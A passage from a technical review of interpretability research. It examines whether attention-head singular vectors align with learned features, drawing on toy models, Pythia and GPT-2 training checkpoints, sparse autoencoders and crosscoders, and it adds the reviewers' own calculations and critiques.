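and do the same for the key features. The size of E_X is its largest absolute eigenvalue, which is 0 for isotropic features. If both sides have size c, let τ = 4c² + 4c. The theorem states that whenever τ is below 1, the sine of the angle between each singular vector and its feature is less than τ/(1 − τ).

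The condition τ < 1 requires c to be below about 0.21. Since a sine never exceeds 1, the bound is informative only for c below about 0.11.

The narrow range partly reflects the proof, which bounds several error terms separately and adds them up. One can do better by asking how far Σ_X⁻¹ can turn a vector. The eigenvalues of I + E_X lie between 1 − c and 1 + c, and the greatest angle through which such a matrix or its inverse can turn any vector has a sine of c. This holds for every c below 1. (The sharper bound is not in the paper.)

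| Anisotropy c | Cosine guaranteed by Theorem 2 | Cosine guaranteed by the sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.96 | 0.999 |
| 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.995 |
| 0.20 | none | 0.98 |
| 0.50 | none | 0.87 |

The values that Franco and colleagues measured in GPT-2 small exceed both bounds. They used sparse autoencoders, networks trained to express each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The 24,576 directions in each layer's dictionary stood in for the features. The size of E_X ranged from 10 to 55 across layers, so even the lowest value is about 50 times the limit of Theorem 2.

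A value of 55 sounds more extreme than it is. It means that the dictionary directions have, on average, 56 times the squared cosine with the most crowded direction that an even spread would give. In 768 dimensions that is 56/768, or 7%, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.27. At the lower end the cosine is about 0.12. Most of a typical direction therefore still lies outside the most crowded one. (These conversions are our own.)

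### Frozen features, stretched in one direction

The theorem doesn't cover this range, so Franco and colleagues tested the range with the frozen-feature experiment mentioned under the first account. They gave the eight features of interest a length of √2 and the other 12 a length of √(1/3), which makes the starting arrangement exactly isotropic. They then multiplied every feature's component along one random direction by √(1 + c), which gives E_X a size of exactly c.

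They varied c from 0 to 50 and repeated the experiment for five random directions. Each time they trained only the head, using the four pairs of interest and the targets from the parameter sweeps. For each feature, they recorded its highest absolute cosine with any of the ten singular vectors on its side. The mean stayed above 0.75 even when c was close to the GPT-2 maximum. Multiplying each singular vector by Σ_X before comparing, which undoes the whitening, raised the mean considerably.

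The figure of 0.75 is weaker evidence than it seems, because the score takes the best of ten matches, and chance alone would give about 0.6. Several features can also match the same singular vector, and the stretching makes this likely. Our own calculations below assume that c = 50 and that each feature of interest had a squared component of 1/10 along the stretched direction, the average for ten dimensions.

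After stretching, any two of these features have an absolute cosine of 0.83. If the four query features each had to match a different singular vector, their mean cosine with those vectors could not exceed 0.77. If all four matched a single vector pointing between them (after flipping signs where needed), the mean could reach 0.94. A high score could therefore come from one singular vector along the crowded direction, a possibility the experiment should exclude.

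Another problem is that the head can still meet its targets exactly after stretching, because Ω can shrink the stretched direction to compensate, as in the shear example in the background section. Each query feature then has a cosine of at most 0.44 with any left singular vector that has a nonzero singular value, and a cosine of 0.90 with a direction whose singular value is zero. A mean above 0.75 would have to come largely from singular vectors with singular values near zero, unless the heads fitted their targets poorly or the features happened to lie mostly away from the stretched direction. Matching each pair to its own singular vector in order of the targets, as in the parameter sweeps, would settle whether the mean does come from those vectors.

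The gain from undoing the whitening has a similar weakness. The method is sound in principle for one pair of interest, as the 60° example showed. But at c = 50, Σ_X multiplies the component along the stretched direction by 51 relative to the others. This turns almost any vector towards that direction, where the features already mostly point. After this step, a random vector with the same average component would have a cosine of about 0.92 with a feature. Showing that undoing the whitening recovers features therefore requires comparing the singular vectors with random vectors treated the same way.

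In one respect, though, crowding is more extreme in the experiment than in GPT-2. At c = 50, the stretched direction holds 85% of the toy features' total squared length, while the most crowded direction in GPT-2's dictionaries holds at most about 7%. Because the same c can mean different amounts of crowding, poor alignment in the toy head at c = 50 wouldn't imply poor alignment in GPT-2. But the experiment stretches only one direction, and GPT-2 may have many crowded ones.

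### Singular vectors that mark a crowd

Franco and colleagues concede that some singular vectors in real models may align with "cone directions", which are directions overrepresented among the features. They reply that people can often interpret the directions found through singular vectors, which suggests that many singular vectors do not align with cone directions. This is some evidence for their view, but a cone direction may also look interpretable if the features partly aligned with it have related meanings.

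If a singular vector corresponds to one feature, a token's component along it should depend mainly on whether that feature is present. If many unrelated features share the vector's direction, they should all change the component, and the vector should lie close to the average activation or a leading principal axis. One can compute the average and the principal axes without knowing any feature directions, and repeat the comparison at every saved checkpoint.

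## Attention heads across the training of language models

Measuring alignment in a language model requires a feature direction obtained independently of the singular vectors. The usual tools supply only candidates. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, finds a direction that predicts a concept, but the model may never use that direction. Sparse autoencoders learn directions from activations alone, without using the head's weights. If a candidate disagrees with a singular vector, either could fail to match the feature.

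Franco and colleagues therefore test a consequence of alignment, which they can check at any checkpoint using only its weights and activations.

### What alignment predicts

As in the toy model, let fᵢ and gⱼ be the strengths of features i and j in the query and the key. Writing both tokens as sums of features turns the kth term of the head's score into

σₖ (Σᵢ fᵢ wᵢᵀuₖ)(Σⱼ gⱼ vₖᵀwⱼ).

If each feature of interest lies along one singular vector and all other features are orthogonal to these vectors, the kth term is large only when the query contains the feature along uₖ and the key contains the feature along vₖ. Most pairs of tokens should contain only a few of a head's features of interest, so only a few terms should be large. Franco and Crovella had observed this pattern, called sparse attention decomposition, in GPT-2 small before the toy model provided a reason to expect it.

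A head can have a sparse decomposition without being low-rank. A low-rank head has few nonzero singular values, so it has few terms for every pair of tokens. An aligned head can have 64 sizeable singular values and still rely on a different handful for each pair.

### Relative attention and two measures of sparsity

As in the toy model, Franco and colleagues decompose relative attention rather than the score itself. For m keys with scores ℓ₁, …, ℓₘ, the relative attention on key j is

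ℓⱼ − (sum of the other scores)/(m − 1).

If four keys score 5, 0, −1 and −2, the relative attention on the first is its score minus the average of the others, or 5 − (−1) = 6. Because the score is linear in the key, subtracting the average of the other keys from sⱼ and scoring the resulting vector gives the same number. That score splits into one term per singular pair, and anything that all the keys share cancels out.

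The measure comes from Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*. Their poster for the study, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, presents it as a linear replacement for the softmax. If a key receives more than an equal share of the attention, its relative attention is positive. The reverse doesn't hold. With scores of 1, 5 and −9, the first key has a relative attention of 3 but receives only 2% of the attention, because the second key takes almost all of it. (The numerical examples here are our own.)

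Two measures then describe how the terms c₁, …, cₙ share out the relative attention. The sparsity score is

S = (average of |cₖ|)² / (average of cₖ²).

The score is 1 when all the terms have the same size and 1/n when only one of the n terms is nonzero, so a lower score means a sparser decomposition. The reconstruction count is the smallest number of terms whose sum is at least the relative attention. The table shows four ways to split a relative attention of 6 into four terms.

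| Terms | Sparsity score S | Reconstruction count |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| 6, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5, 2, −1, 0 | 0.53 | 2 |
| 7, −6, 6, −1 | 0.82 | 1 |

The two measures conflict in the last row. The count is 1 because the first term exceeds the total, but the decomposition isn't sparse. It has other large terms, and terms of opposite sign cancel.

Because of cancellation, even a head with no alignment can produce a small reconstruction count by chance. Suppose a head has 64 equal singular values, and the components of the query and key along its singular vectors are independent and normally distributed. S is then about 0.4, and uneven singular values lower it further. The terms largely cancel, so the two or three largest are usually enough to match the total.

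Perfect alignment wouldn't bring S close to 1/64 either. Suppose one aligned feature pair is present, and each token also contains 100 other features of the same strength, pointing in random directions in 768 dimensions. The aligned term is about eight times the typical size of the others, but there are 63 others, so S comes to a little under 0.3. Both estimates are our own. They suggest that S could differ only modestly between aligned and unaligned heads, and that a value of S is hard to interpret without a comparison.

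### One prompt through 130 checkpoints

Franco and colleagues tracked both measures through the training of Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter language model whose developers published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved throughout training. They used 130 checkpoints, 1,000 training steps apart (they write "epochs" instead of "steps").

Franco and colleagues gave each checkpoint the same prompt, which introduces Simon and Andrew at a restaurant and ends with "Simon decided to give a basketball to". The correct next word is "Andrew". Interpretability researchers call this task indirect object identification and have studied it heavily. Tigges and colleagues had already traced the circuit of attention heads that Pythia-160M uses for it. Franco and colleagues took 12 heads from that circuit, with one pair of tokens for each head.

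| Role of the heads | Number | Query token | Key token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 1 | "and" | first "Simon" |
| Induction | 3 | second "Simon" | "and" |
| S-inhibition | 3 | final "to" | second "Simon" |
| Name mover | 4 | final "to" | "Andrew" |
| Copy suppression | 1 | final "to" | second "Simon" |

In the standard account of this circuit, the previous-token head records at "and" that the previous token was "Simon". The induction heads use that record to detect that the second "Simon" is a repeat. The S-inhibition heads move this information to the final "to", where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "Simon" and copy "Andrew" instead.

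Averaged over the 12 heads, S fell during training, and its curve resembled the toy model's curve for inputs with one pair of interest. The reconstruction count also fell, and by the end one to four singular vectors were typically enough. In the four heads that Franco and colleagues show in detail, a few terms supplied most of the relative attention at the end of training but not at the start.

Franco and colleagues then rotated the singular vectors at random while keeping the singular values the same. With the rotated vectors, S no longer fell during training. This rules out the explanation that training merely gave each head a few large singular values, because the rotated heads had the same values. The rotated heads also provide a chance level for S. The paper reports this comparison only for S, so the final count of one to four is weaker evidence than it looks, and less informative than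 the decline in the count.

The rotation changes the head's QK matrix as well as the split into terms, so there is no longer any reason to expect the head to attend from "to" to "Andrew". The control therefore shows that the real singular vectors have some special relation to these tokens, as they must in any head that attends to them.

A stricter control would keep the score fixed. The score is the inner product of a query vector and a key vector with 64 numbers each, and rotating both vectors together changes the 64 products without changing their sum. With the right choice of coordinates, these products are exactly the singular terms. If the singular terms were sparser than those from random rotations of the same two vectors, this would show that the singular vectors give an unusually compact account of the head's attention. (This control is our suggestion.)

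### What else could make the score fall

Franco and colleagues chose heads and token pairs that matter to the finished model. Early in training, the same heads may not yet attend to these pairs, and the tokens may lack the features that the heads later attend to. In the toy model, decompositions stayed spread out whenever a token pair contained no feature of interest. S could therefore fall in Pythia because the features appear in the activations, even if the singular vectors match them no better than before. Comparing pairs that a head attends to with pairs that it does not, at the same checkpoint, would help to show whether S falls for this reason or because the match improves.

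The 12 heads are also a small share of the model's 144, and they come from a circuit that researchers could identify because its heads have clear roles. Heads with less clear roles may decompose less neatly. Even some of the 12 didn't become very sparse. Franco and colleagues suggest that more features are involved in those heads. That may be right, but the explanation makes the prediction hard to refute, since a spread-out decomposition could mean either many aligned features or no alignment.

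A sparse decomposition doesn't establish alignment either. In the earlier example with features 60° apart, feature 1 lies halfway between the head's two singular vectors, with a cosine of 0.707 to each. When both tokens contain only feature 1, the score of 2 splits into terms of 1.58 and 0.42. If the head had 62 further singular pairs that contributed nothing, S would be 0.023, close to the minimum of 0.016. The decomposition would be almost as sparse as possible, although no singular vector points within 45° of the feature. (This calculation is our own.)

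A small count therefore shows that the head reads a few dimensions of each token, but not whether each dimension is a feature. It is equally consistent with one-to-one alignment and with the weaker idea, in Franco and Crovella's 2024 study, that each feature is a combination of a few singular vectors.

### Large terms from small singular values

In Pythia, the largest terms often belonged to the smallest singular values. Franco and colleagues use this as further evidence against the low-rank explanation, since a head that relied on its largest singular values would show the reverse. But this result differs from the toy model, where the pairs with the highest targets had the largest singular values.

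Differences in length could account for the mismatch. If a query feature of length a and a key feature of length b both align with a singular pair, their score is aσb. Take two such pairs:

| | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each feature | 10 | 1 |
| Required score | 20 | 10 |
| Singular value needed | 0.2 | 10 |

Pair A contributes twice as much to the score as pair B, with a singular value 50 times smaller. The head would probably learn it first as well. In the one-number model from the optimiser account, early growth is proportional to ab times the required score, which is 2,000 for pair A and 10 for pair B. So if features differ greatly in length, the order of the singular values can be the opposite of the order in which a head learned the pairs. (This example is our own.)

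Another possibility, less favourable to alignment, is that all the queries share a large component along some uₖ. The softmax doesn't cancel a shared component, as explained in the third account, so a small singular value could produce a large term for almost any query, whichever features it contains. This could be tested by checking whether the term stays large when the head receives unrelated queries.

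### More prompts

Franco and colleagues also measured the reconstruction count in the fully trained GPT-2 small, using 128 prompts for the same task that varied the names, their order, the objects and the wording. The typical count differed between heads but was small in most cases. Pythia uses rotary position embeddings and GPT-2 doesn't, so the small counts don't depend on them. The GPT-2 result covers only the end of training, and the same question about chance applies to its counts as to Pythia's.

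Relying on one prompt is riskier for Pythia than for GPT-2. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt in this task and recorded which singular vectors carried each connection. They used both orders of the names and 15 wordings, such as sentences starting with "While" or "Then".

GPT-2's circuits fell into two clusters according to the order of the names, and the wording made no clear difference. Pythia-160M's circuits formed more clusters, which were small and depended on the wording. Pythia's training curves were measured with one wording, so they may describe only some of the singular vectors that its heads use for this task.

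The traces also show that a head can do the same job with different inputs. GPT-2's head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is a name mover. When the correct name comes second in the sentence, four earlier heads mark it with a signal that an automatic labelling procedure described as "second item in a parallel pair". When the correct name comes first, that description doesn't apply, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about repeated structure. The overall signals the head received at the final token in the two cases had a negative cosine similarity. A head's role doesn't determine its features of interest, so a study of alignment needs enough prompts to bring out the different features.

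### Do singular directions do anything in finished models?

Several groups have intervened on singular directions to test whether they affect a model's behaviour. These studies cover only fully trained models, but they provide evidence about whether the terms in a sparse decomposition correspond to anything.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, in *Talking Heads* (2024), split the heads of GPT-2 into components, one for each singular direction, and measured how strongly each component communicates with the query side of head 9.9. In each of four heads that earlier work on the circuit had missed, one component stood out. The strongest link came from the first component of head 8.3. After a phrase such as "I saw the", this head gave likely nouns an average of about 35% of its attention and unlikely ones about 5%. Steering the component increased head 9.9's attention to the token that head 8.3 attended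 to, but not consistently.

This evidence is partly about a different matrix, because the components describe what earlier heads write into the activations, while the singular vectors of Ω describe what a head reads. A direction probably has a function if one head writes along it and a later head's Ω reads it strongly.

The same work also describes an exception to one feature per direction. When a prompt lists several objects, the model gives each object its own slice of a small shared space. Adding objects squeezes the middle ones into a small region. The singular vectors identify the shared space, but individual objects don't each have their own.

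Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used an optimiser to select the directions that matter. They multiplied each singular value, in attention heads and in the layers between them, by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They then optimised these numbers to make their total as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original ones. They applied this method to sentences where the model must predict an indirect object, a gendered pronoun or a number larger than one already given.

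Shrinking most of the numbers changed the model's behaviour little. Each name-mover head kept several important directions, which Ahmad and colleagues interpret as separate functions within one head. This agrees with the toy head, where separate singular pairs also have separate functions. In the pronoun task, changing the strength of certain directions moved the prediction towards "he" or "she". But a sparse selection shows only that a few singular directions are enough. Showing that they are better than other directions would require repeating the optimisation with rotated ones.

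Franco and Crovella's 2025 study starts from a single act of attention. It looks for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head wouldn't have attended to the token if those components hadn't written to that subspace. The method has two steps:

1. Choose the fewest singular vectors whose terms add up to the relative attention.
2. Divide that sum among the earlier components that wrote to those directions, and again choose the fewest that account for the total.

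The resulting subspaces had very few dimensions. Removing the signals in them affected the model's performance on the task, even though the activations before and after removal had very high cosine similarity.

The effect on performance is the informative part. Removing a query's component along uₖ always lowers the head's score by exactly the kth term, so an effect on attention follows from arithmetic. In the 60° example, removing the component along the first singular vector lowers the score from 2 to 0.42, although no feature lies along that vector. Even an effect on performance shows only that the direction carries something useful, which could be part of a feature or a mixture of several. (This argument is our own.)

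Some singular directions had a clear function but didn't represent a concept in the text. Franco and Crovella's poster describes "control signals" that create attention sinks, tokens that absorb attention whatever the text is about. The signal is in the token that receives the attention in GPT-2, and in the token that attends in Google's Gemma-2 2B. These signals could make a decomposition sparse even if no concept aligns with a singular vector.

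Franco, Rohr and colleagues found that the 2025 method included components that the head's attention didn't depend on, because relative attention only approximates the softmax. Their replacement works with candidate signals, each of which is what one earlier component writes along one singular vector. It measures how each candidate affects the actual attention weight, then removes candidates, starting with the most influential, until the attention falls below a threshold. It also moves the bias terms and the rotary rotation from the head into the tokens, so that each head has a single Ω for all distances.

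For indirect objects, the average GPT-2 circuit shrank from 205 components and 639 connections to 85 components and 154 connections. Most of the signals used one singular direction. This is close to what we would expect from one-to-one alignment, but the method is biased toward this result because it builds every candidate from one direction.

They also tested whether the signals have a recognisable meaning. For each signal from 100 prompts, a language model read the token pairs in ordinary text that most activated the signal and wrote a short description. In a second stage, a language model judged whether the description fitted these top pairs and a set of random ones. A signal counted as interpretable if the description was accepted significantly more often for the top pairs than for the random ones, after correcting for the large number of tests.

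| Model | Signals tested | Interpretable | Median accuracy of descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 13,406 | 63% | 0.70 |
| Pythia-160M | 15,316 | 50% | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2 2B | 22,223 | 31% | 0.60 |

For comparison, descriptions of sparse autoencoder features had a median accuracy of 0.76 in an earlier study. One might expect a larger gap, since autoencoder training explicitly encourages features to separate, while singular vectors come straight from the head's weights. But half of the signals in Pythia-160M and most of those in Gemma failed the test. Failure could mean that several features share the direction, or that the language model wrote a bad description. Passing only requires the description to do better on the top pairs than on random ones, so a crowded direction of the kind discussed in the third account could pass.

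The same caution applies to Pan and colleagues' interpretable pairs in vision models. Together, the studies of finished models make it likely that many singular directions have a function, but they give much less reason to think that each direction is exactly one feature.

### Attention spectra during training

Other records of attention weights during training are less specific because they track sizes but not directions. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026), for example, tracks the singular values of the query, key, value and output matrices separately, and compares each matrix with the same matrix at the previous checkpoint by cosine similarity.

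Such a record can show when the weights change most, but the singular values of W_Q and W_K don't determine those of Ω. Let W_Q be diagonal with entries 2 and 1. If W_K is the same matrix, Ω has singular values 4 and 1. If W_K instead has first row (0, 1) and second row (2, 0), its own singular values are still 2 and 1, but those of Ω are 2 and 2. (The example is our own.)

Gupta, Nadkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Query Expansion and Key Specialization in Transformer Attention Geometry*, come closer to the question by measuring how many dimensions the queries and keys occupy after the weights have acted on the activations. Their measure is the participation ratio,

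(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal axes. Dividing it by the number of axes gives the same formula as S, applied to variances instead of attention terms. A low participation ratio therefore means that a few axes hold most of the variance.

Researchers trained 36 small character-level transformers with four, six or eight layers, and averaged the results over random seeds to obtain 54 trajectories, each following one layer through training. The queries came to occupy more dimensions in 49 of the trajectories, and the keys came to occupy fewer in 50. In all 54, the number of dimensions the queries occupied rose relative to the number the keys occupied. As the keys narrowed, the table of scores between tokens tended to have a lower effective rank, a related count of dimensions, and attention became more concentrated.

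To test whether the keys caused this, Gupta and colleagues trained eight-layer models with five seeds and changed the singular values of W_K during training. Entropy measures how evenly a head spreads its attention, so lower entropy means sharper attention.

| Change to W_K every 100 steps | Effective rank of the scores | Attention entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.71 | 2.19 |
| Shrink all singular values after the 32nd | 6.03 | 2.08 |
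| Restore the initial singular values | 11.13 | 2.29 |

The singular values of the weights therefore affect how sharply a head attends. The final loss ranged only from 1.207 to 1.227 across these three conditions, so models with quite different spectra predicted text about equally well. This makes the spectrum a poor guide to what a head has learned.

The starting weights also had a lasting effect. In some runs, W_K began as a copy of W_Q, so Ω was symmetric and each left singular vector equalled the corresponding right one. After 45 passes through the data, the two matrices still had an average alignment of 0.45, compared with 0.19 when they started independently. The losses were again almost equal. Part of the structure of Ω can thus reflect its initial values, so a singular vector may not correspond to anything in the data.

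The pattern of widening queries and narrowing keys mostly didn't hold in public language models. Gupta and colleagues fitted trends to six series of checkpoints, from GPT-2 small and several sizes of Pythia and SmolLM2. The queries widened relative to the keys over the whole run only in the smallest Pythia model. In GPT-2 small, they did so sharply within the first few percent of training, after which the keys recovered and the gap shrank. The small models may therefore have captured only an early phase.

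But the keys did narrow over training in all three Pythia models, including the 160-million-parameter model in which Franco and colleagues saw S fall. If keys differ along only a few directions, and those directions are close to singular vectors, every relative attention will have few large terms. The random rotation doesn't exclude this explanation, because it moves the singular vectors away from the directions in which the keys vary. The two explanations differ in which terms they predict will be large. If singular vectors align with features, token pairs with different features of interest should use different singular pairs, as they do in the toy model, whereas if the keys have merely narrowed, the same few singular pairs should dominate whatever the tokens contain.

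## Feature directions across the training of language models

The toy model's features exist from the first step as columns of W, and training only moves them. A language model starts with random weights, so most of its features have to form before they can align with anything. Several groups have estimated feature directions at many points in pretraining, which helps show when features form and how much they move afterwards.

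### Estimating directions with sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns two vectors for each feature. The encoder vector eᵢ detects the feature in an activation x, and the decoder vector dᵢ adds it to the reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢᵀx + bᵢ) and x̂ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

In the standard version, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …) and keeps every decoder vector at length 1. The second term pushes most of the strengths fᵢ to zero, so the autoencoder describes each activation with only a few features. The sum of decoder vectors weighted by these strengths has the same form as the toy model's r = Wf, so each decoder vector dᵢ estimates a feature direction.

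The encoder vector can point elsewhere. When features overlap, a good detector for one of them tilts away from the others, like the whitened singular vector in Theorem 1. A head's singular vector may therefore match a feature's encoder vector better than its decoder vector, and a comparison should include both. (This suggestion is our own.)

Low reconstruction error doesn't show that the model uses a direction. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split activations into components at eight checkpoints of seven models. They used four older methods, including singular value decomposition, instead of sparse autoencoders. They kept 73% of the components, by weight, when selecting them to reconstruct the activations, but 6.6% when selecting them to preserve the model's predictions. The smaller set lowered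 accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, although its squared error was 96% of the activations' variance. Most of the variance therefore mattered little to the predictions tested. A sparse autoencoder also minimises squared error, so many of its directions may have no function in the model.

### Keeping track of one feature

In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained a separate sparse autoencoder at each of six checkpoints of a Japanese–English model with 1.8 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from steps 10, 100, 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 988,240. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and used 32 of them to describe each activation.

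This design allows comparisons between whole sets of features but doesn't follow any single feature through training. For example, feature 9 at step 10,000 responds to the Japanese word for "equipment", while feature 9 at the final step responds to passages that define a term. Their shared number doesn't connect them, because each autoencoder numbers its features separately.

Matching features by direction is also unreliable. Autoencoders trained on the same data from different random seeds learn partly different features, so a missing match could come from the autoencoder rather than the model. A single dictionary (the set of directions an autoencoder learns) can't be assumed to work for all of training. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted a dictionary to Pythia-160M's final unembedding matrix, which turns the last activation into a score for each possible next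 token. The dictionary reconstructed the final matrix well but failed on early checkpoints.

One remedy is to start each autoencoder from the previous one. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) did this for Pythia-410M, so that each feature kept its number. The later autoencoders needed less than a twentieth of the first one's training steps. The method is biased toward continuity, because a new autoencoder may stay close to its starting point even if another solution would fit better. Xu and colleagues report that, in control experiments, the method alone did not explain the features' convergence.

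The other remedy is a crosscoder, a dictionary shared across checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B. For each token, the crosscoder takes the activations from all 32 checkpoints and computes a single list of feature strengths. It then reconstructs each checkpoint's activation with decoder vectors specific to that checkpoint, so each feature has one strength per token but 32 directions.

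The decoder vectors can also differ in length. The sparsity penalty multiplies a feature's strength by the length of its decoder vector, so the vector shrinks at checkpoints where the feature does not help. Ge and colleagues use this length to measure how far a feature has developed. To check this measure, they trained linear probes to detect each feature at each checkpoint. The probes' errors fell as the decoder vectors grew, with an average correlation of −0.87.

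| Study | What the dictionary describes | Checkpoints | How features keep their identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaba and colleagues | Activations, layer 12 of 24 | 6 | They don't |
| Xu and colleagues | Activations, mainly layer 4 of Pythia-410M | A series from step 0 to the end | Each dictionary starts from the last |
| Ge and colleagues | Activations, mainly middle layers | 32 | One shared dictionary |
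| He and colleagues | Unembedding weights | 32 | One shared dictionary |

Sharing activation strengths across checkpoints assumes that a feature responds to the same tokens throughout training. If a feature first responds to one word and later to a whole concept, the crosscoder has to either split it into separate features or use one set of strengths that fits both stages imperfectly.

Crosscoders also become harder to train when the checkpoints are far apart in training. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained them on pairs and triplets of Pythia-1B checkpoints. Replacing the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly raised the loss by less than 0.2. When the checkpoints were far apart, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more features never activated.

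The choice of checkpoints can change which kinds of features a crosscoder finds. In He and colleagues' main dictionary for Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix, 24% of features were strong early in training and then decayed. When they fitted a dictionary only to checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share was 0.02%.

### When features form

Ge and colleagues found two main groups of features in Pythia. Features in the first group were already present in the randomly initialized network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered, and then gradually faded. Features in the second group began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000 and reached full strength at various later times. In the two lowest layers of Pythia-160M, most features existed from the start, probably because these layers mainly represent single tokens.

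Before step 1,000, the model mostly learned how often each token occurs and which tokens tend to follow which. Its loss approached the lowest possible for a model that knows only these frequencies.

Features that formed later usually lasted, with most present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. That is close to the maximum for a feature that forms at step 1,000, because only 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%, come from that step or later. (The comparison is our own.)

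More complex features tended to reach full strength later, though the correlation was only 0.31. In Pythia-6.9B, features that record the previous token appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which respond when a sequence starts to repeat, mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

Inaba and colleagues found a similar progression in the bilingual model. At step 100, features responded to apparently random fragments. By step 10,000, many responded to a single word in one language, such as "known". By the end, more responded to a meaning shared by both languages. The researchers judged only 100 features per checkpoint by hand, so the evidence for this shift from words to concepts is limited.

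Xu and colleagues measured how gradually features form. For each feature, they took the 25 tokens that activated it most at the end of training and tracked how similar those tokens' activations were at earlier checkpoints, compared with those of random tokens. The similarity was high from the start for features tied to a single token, but for features that represent concepts it began low, rose smoothly and levelled off.

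These dates complicate the optimiser account. In the toy model, the order in which pairs aligned could reflect the strength of their targets, but a head in a language model might align with previous-token features before induction features simply because the previous-token features formed first. To test the account, one would need to compare features that formed at about the same time but affect the head's attention to different degrees.

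### How far directions turn

Ge and colleagues compared each feature's decoder vectors across checkpoints. Directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal on average. After that, they rotated slowly, and the final directions were still clearly similar to those just after step 1,000.

The sharp turn may not be a rotation at all. The published average covers features that formed during training, which hardly exist before step 1,000. The crosscoder still gives each of them a short decoder vector at those early checkpoints, because its design prevents the length from reaching zero. The direction of such a vector may mean little, and two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal anyway. The slow rotation afterwards is better evidence of movement, because by then the features are present. (This interpretation is our own.)

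Xu and colleagues also found that many features kept changing direction after they had formed and settled only late in training. They counted a feature as formed once its meaning stayed stable until the end of training. Similarity to the final direction was low at first, rose rapidly, and then levelled off near its maximum.

This late movement resembles the toy run, where some features turned after the head had begun to respond to them. But measuring a feature against its own earlier direction doesn't show whether it moved relative to a head. Suppose that every activation rotates by 30° between two checkpoints and the weights that read the activations rotate with them. Every feature's cosine with its old direction could fall to 0.87, while its cosine with every singular vector stays the same. One could estimate the rotation that best maps all the old directions onto the new ones, remove it,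 and measure the movement that remains. (The example is our own.)

### Whether features separate

The toy model predicts that features of interest become orthogonal to one another and to the other features. Ge and colleagues measured a related quantity, which they adapted from Elhage and colleagues. With d̂ᵢ as the unit vector along dᵢ, the dimensionality of feature i is

‖dᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (d̂ᵢᵀdⱼ)².

A feature's dimensionality is 1 if it is orthogonal to all the others, and 0.5 if it is one of a pair of equal length pointing in opposite directions. Each feature in the pentagon from the background section has a dimensionality of 0.4, so the five add up to 2, the dimension of the plane.

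In both Pythia models, the total dimensionality of all features fell and then rose again around step 1,000. In the largest dictionary for Pythia-160M, it eventually reached about 70% of the available dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the features present at the start are compressed to make room for new ones.

However, we can't tell from the total whether a head's features of interest have separated. In the toy model without a head, 20 features form ten opposed pairs in ten dimensions, each feature with a dimensionality of ½, for a total of 20 × ½ = 10. With one pair of interest, its two features each have a dimensionality of 1. By our own calculation, if the other 18 have equal lengths and spread evenly over eight dimensions, each has a dimensionality of 8/18, and the total is again 10. To detect the separation, we would have to identify the features that affect a given head and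 check whether their individual dimensionalities rise.

### How the unembedding matrix comes to read features

Like a head's QK matrix, the unembedding matrix reads activations along learned directions. It has one row per vocabulary token, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the last activation. He and colleagues fitted shared dictionaries to these rows in three Pythia models and in OLMo-2-7B, another model with public checkpoints. The dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variance.

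To find when the matrix changed most, they combined six measures, including changes in the length and direction of the decoder vectors. In all three Pythia models, the combined score peaked between steps 512 and about 1,600, overlapping the period when most of Ge and colleagues' new features began to form. In OLMo-2-7B, the score peaked between steps 9,000 and 28,000, but the peak was not statistically distinguishable from chance.

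The matrix also began to reflect word meaning around this time. For Pythia-160M, He and colleagues trained probes to recognise 35 categories, such as nouns for animals, from the rows alone. The probes could recognise all 35 categories by step 1,000, and their median accuracy rose from 50%, the chance level, to 87% by the end of training.

In Pythia-6.9B, the activations encoded whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the unembedding matrix could use that information. By step 512, a probe classified subjects as singular or plural almost perfectly, but the model's accuracy in choosing between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance. Unembedding matrices from other intermediate checkpoints did no better on the same activations.

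At step 1,000 of Pythia-1B's training, the activations apparently already encoded grammatical number along a direction that the unembedding matrix was still moving towards. When He et al. replaced the unembedding matrix at that step with the final one, accuracy on verb forms rose from 80% to 92.5%. Accuracy was only 57% when they first rotated the final matrix to match the step-1,000 matrix as closely as possible, so the gain depended on the final matrix's actual directions.

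The toy run tentatively showed the reverse order, with singular vectors tending to move before features. The comparison is loose, because an unembedding matrix is not an attention head and part of the evidence comes from probes. But another experiment suggests the order may depend on the training settings.

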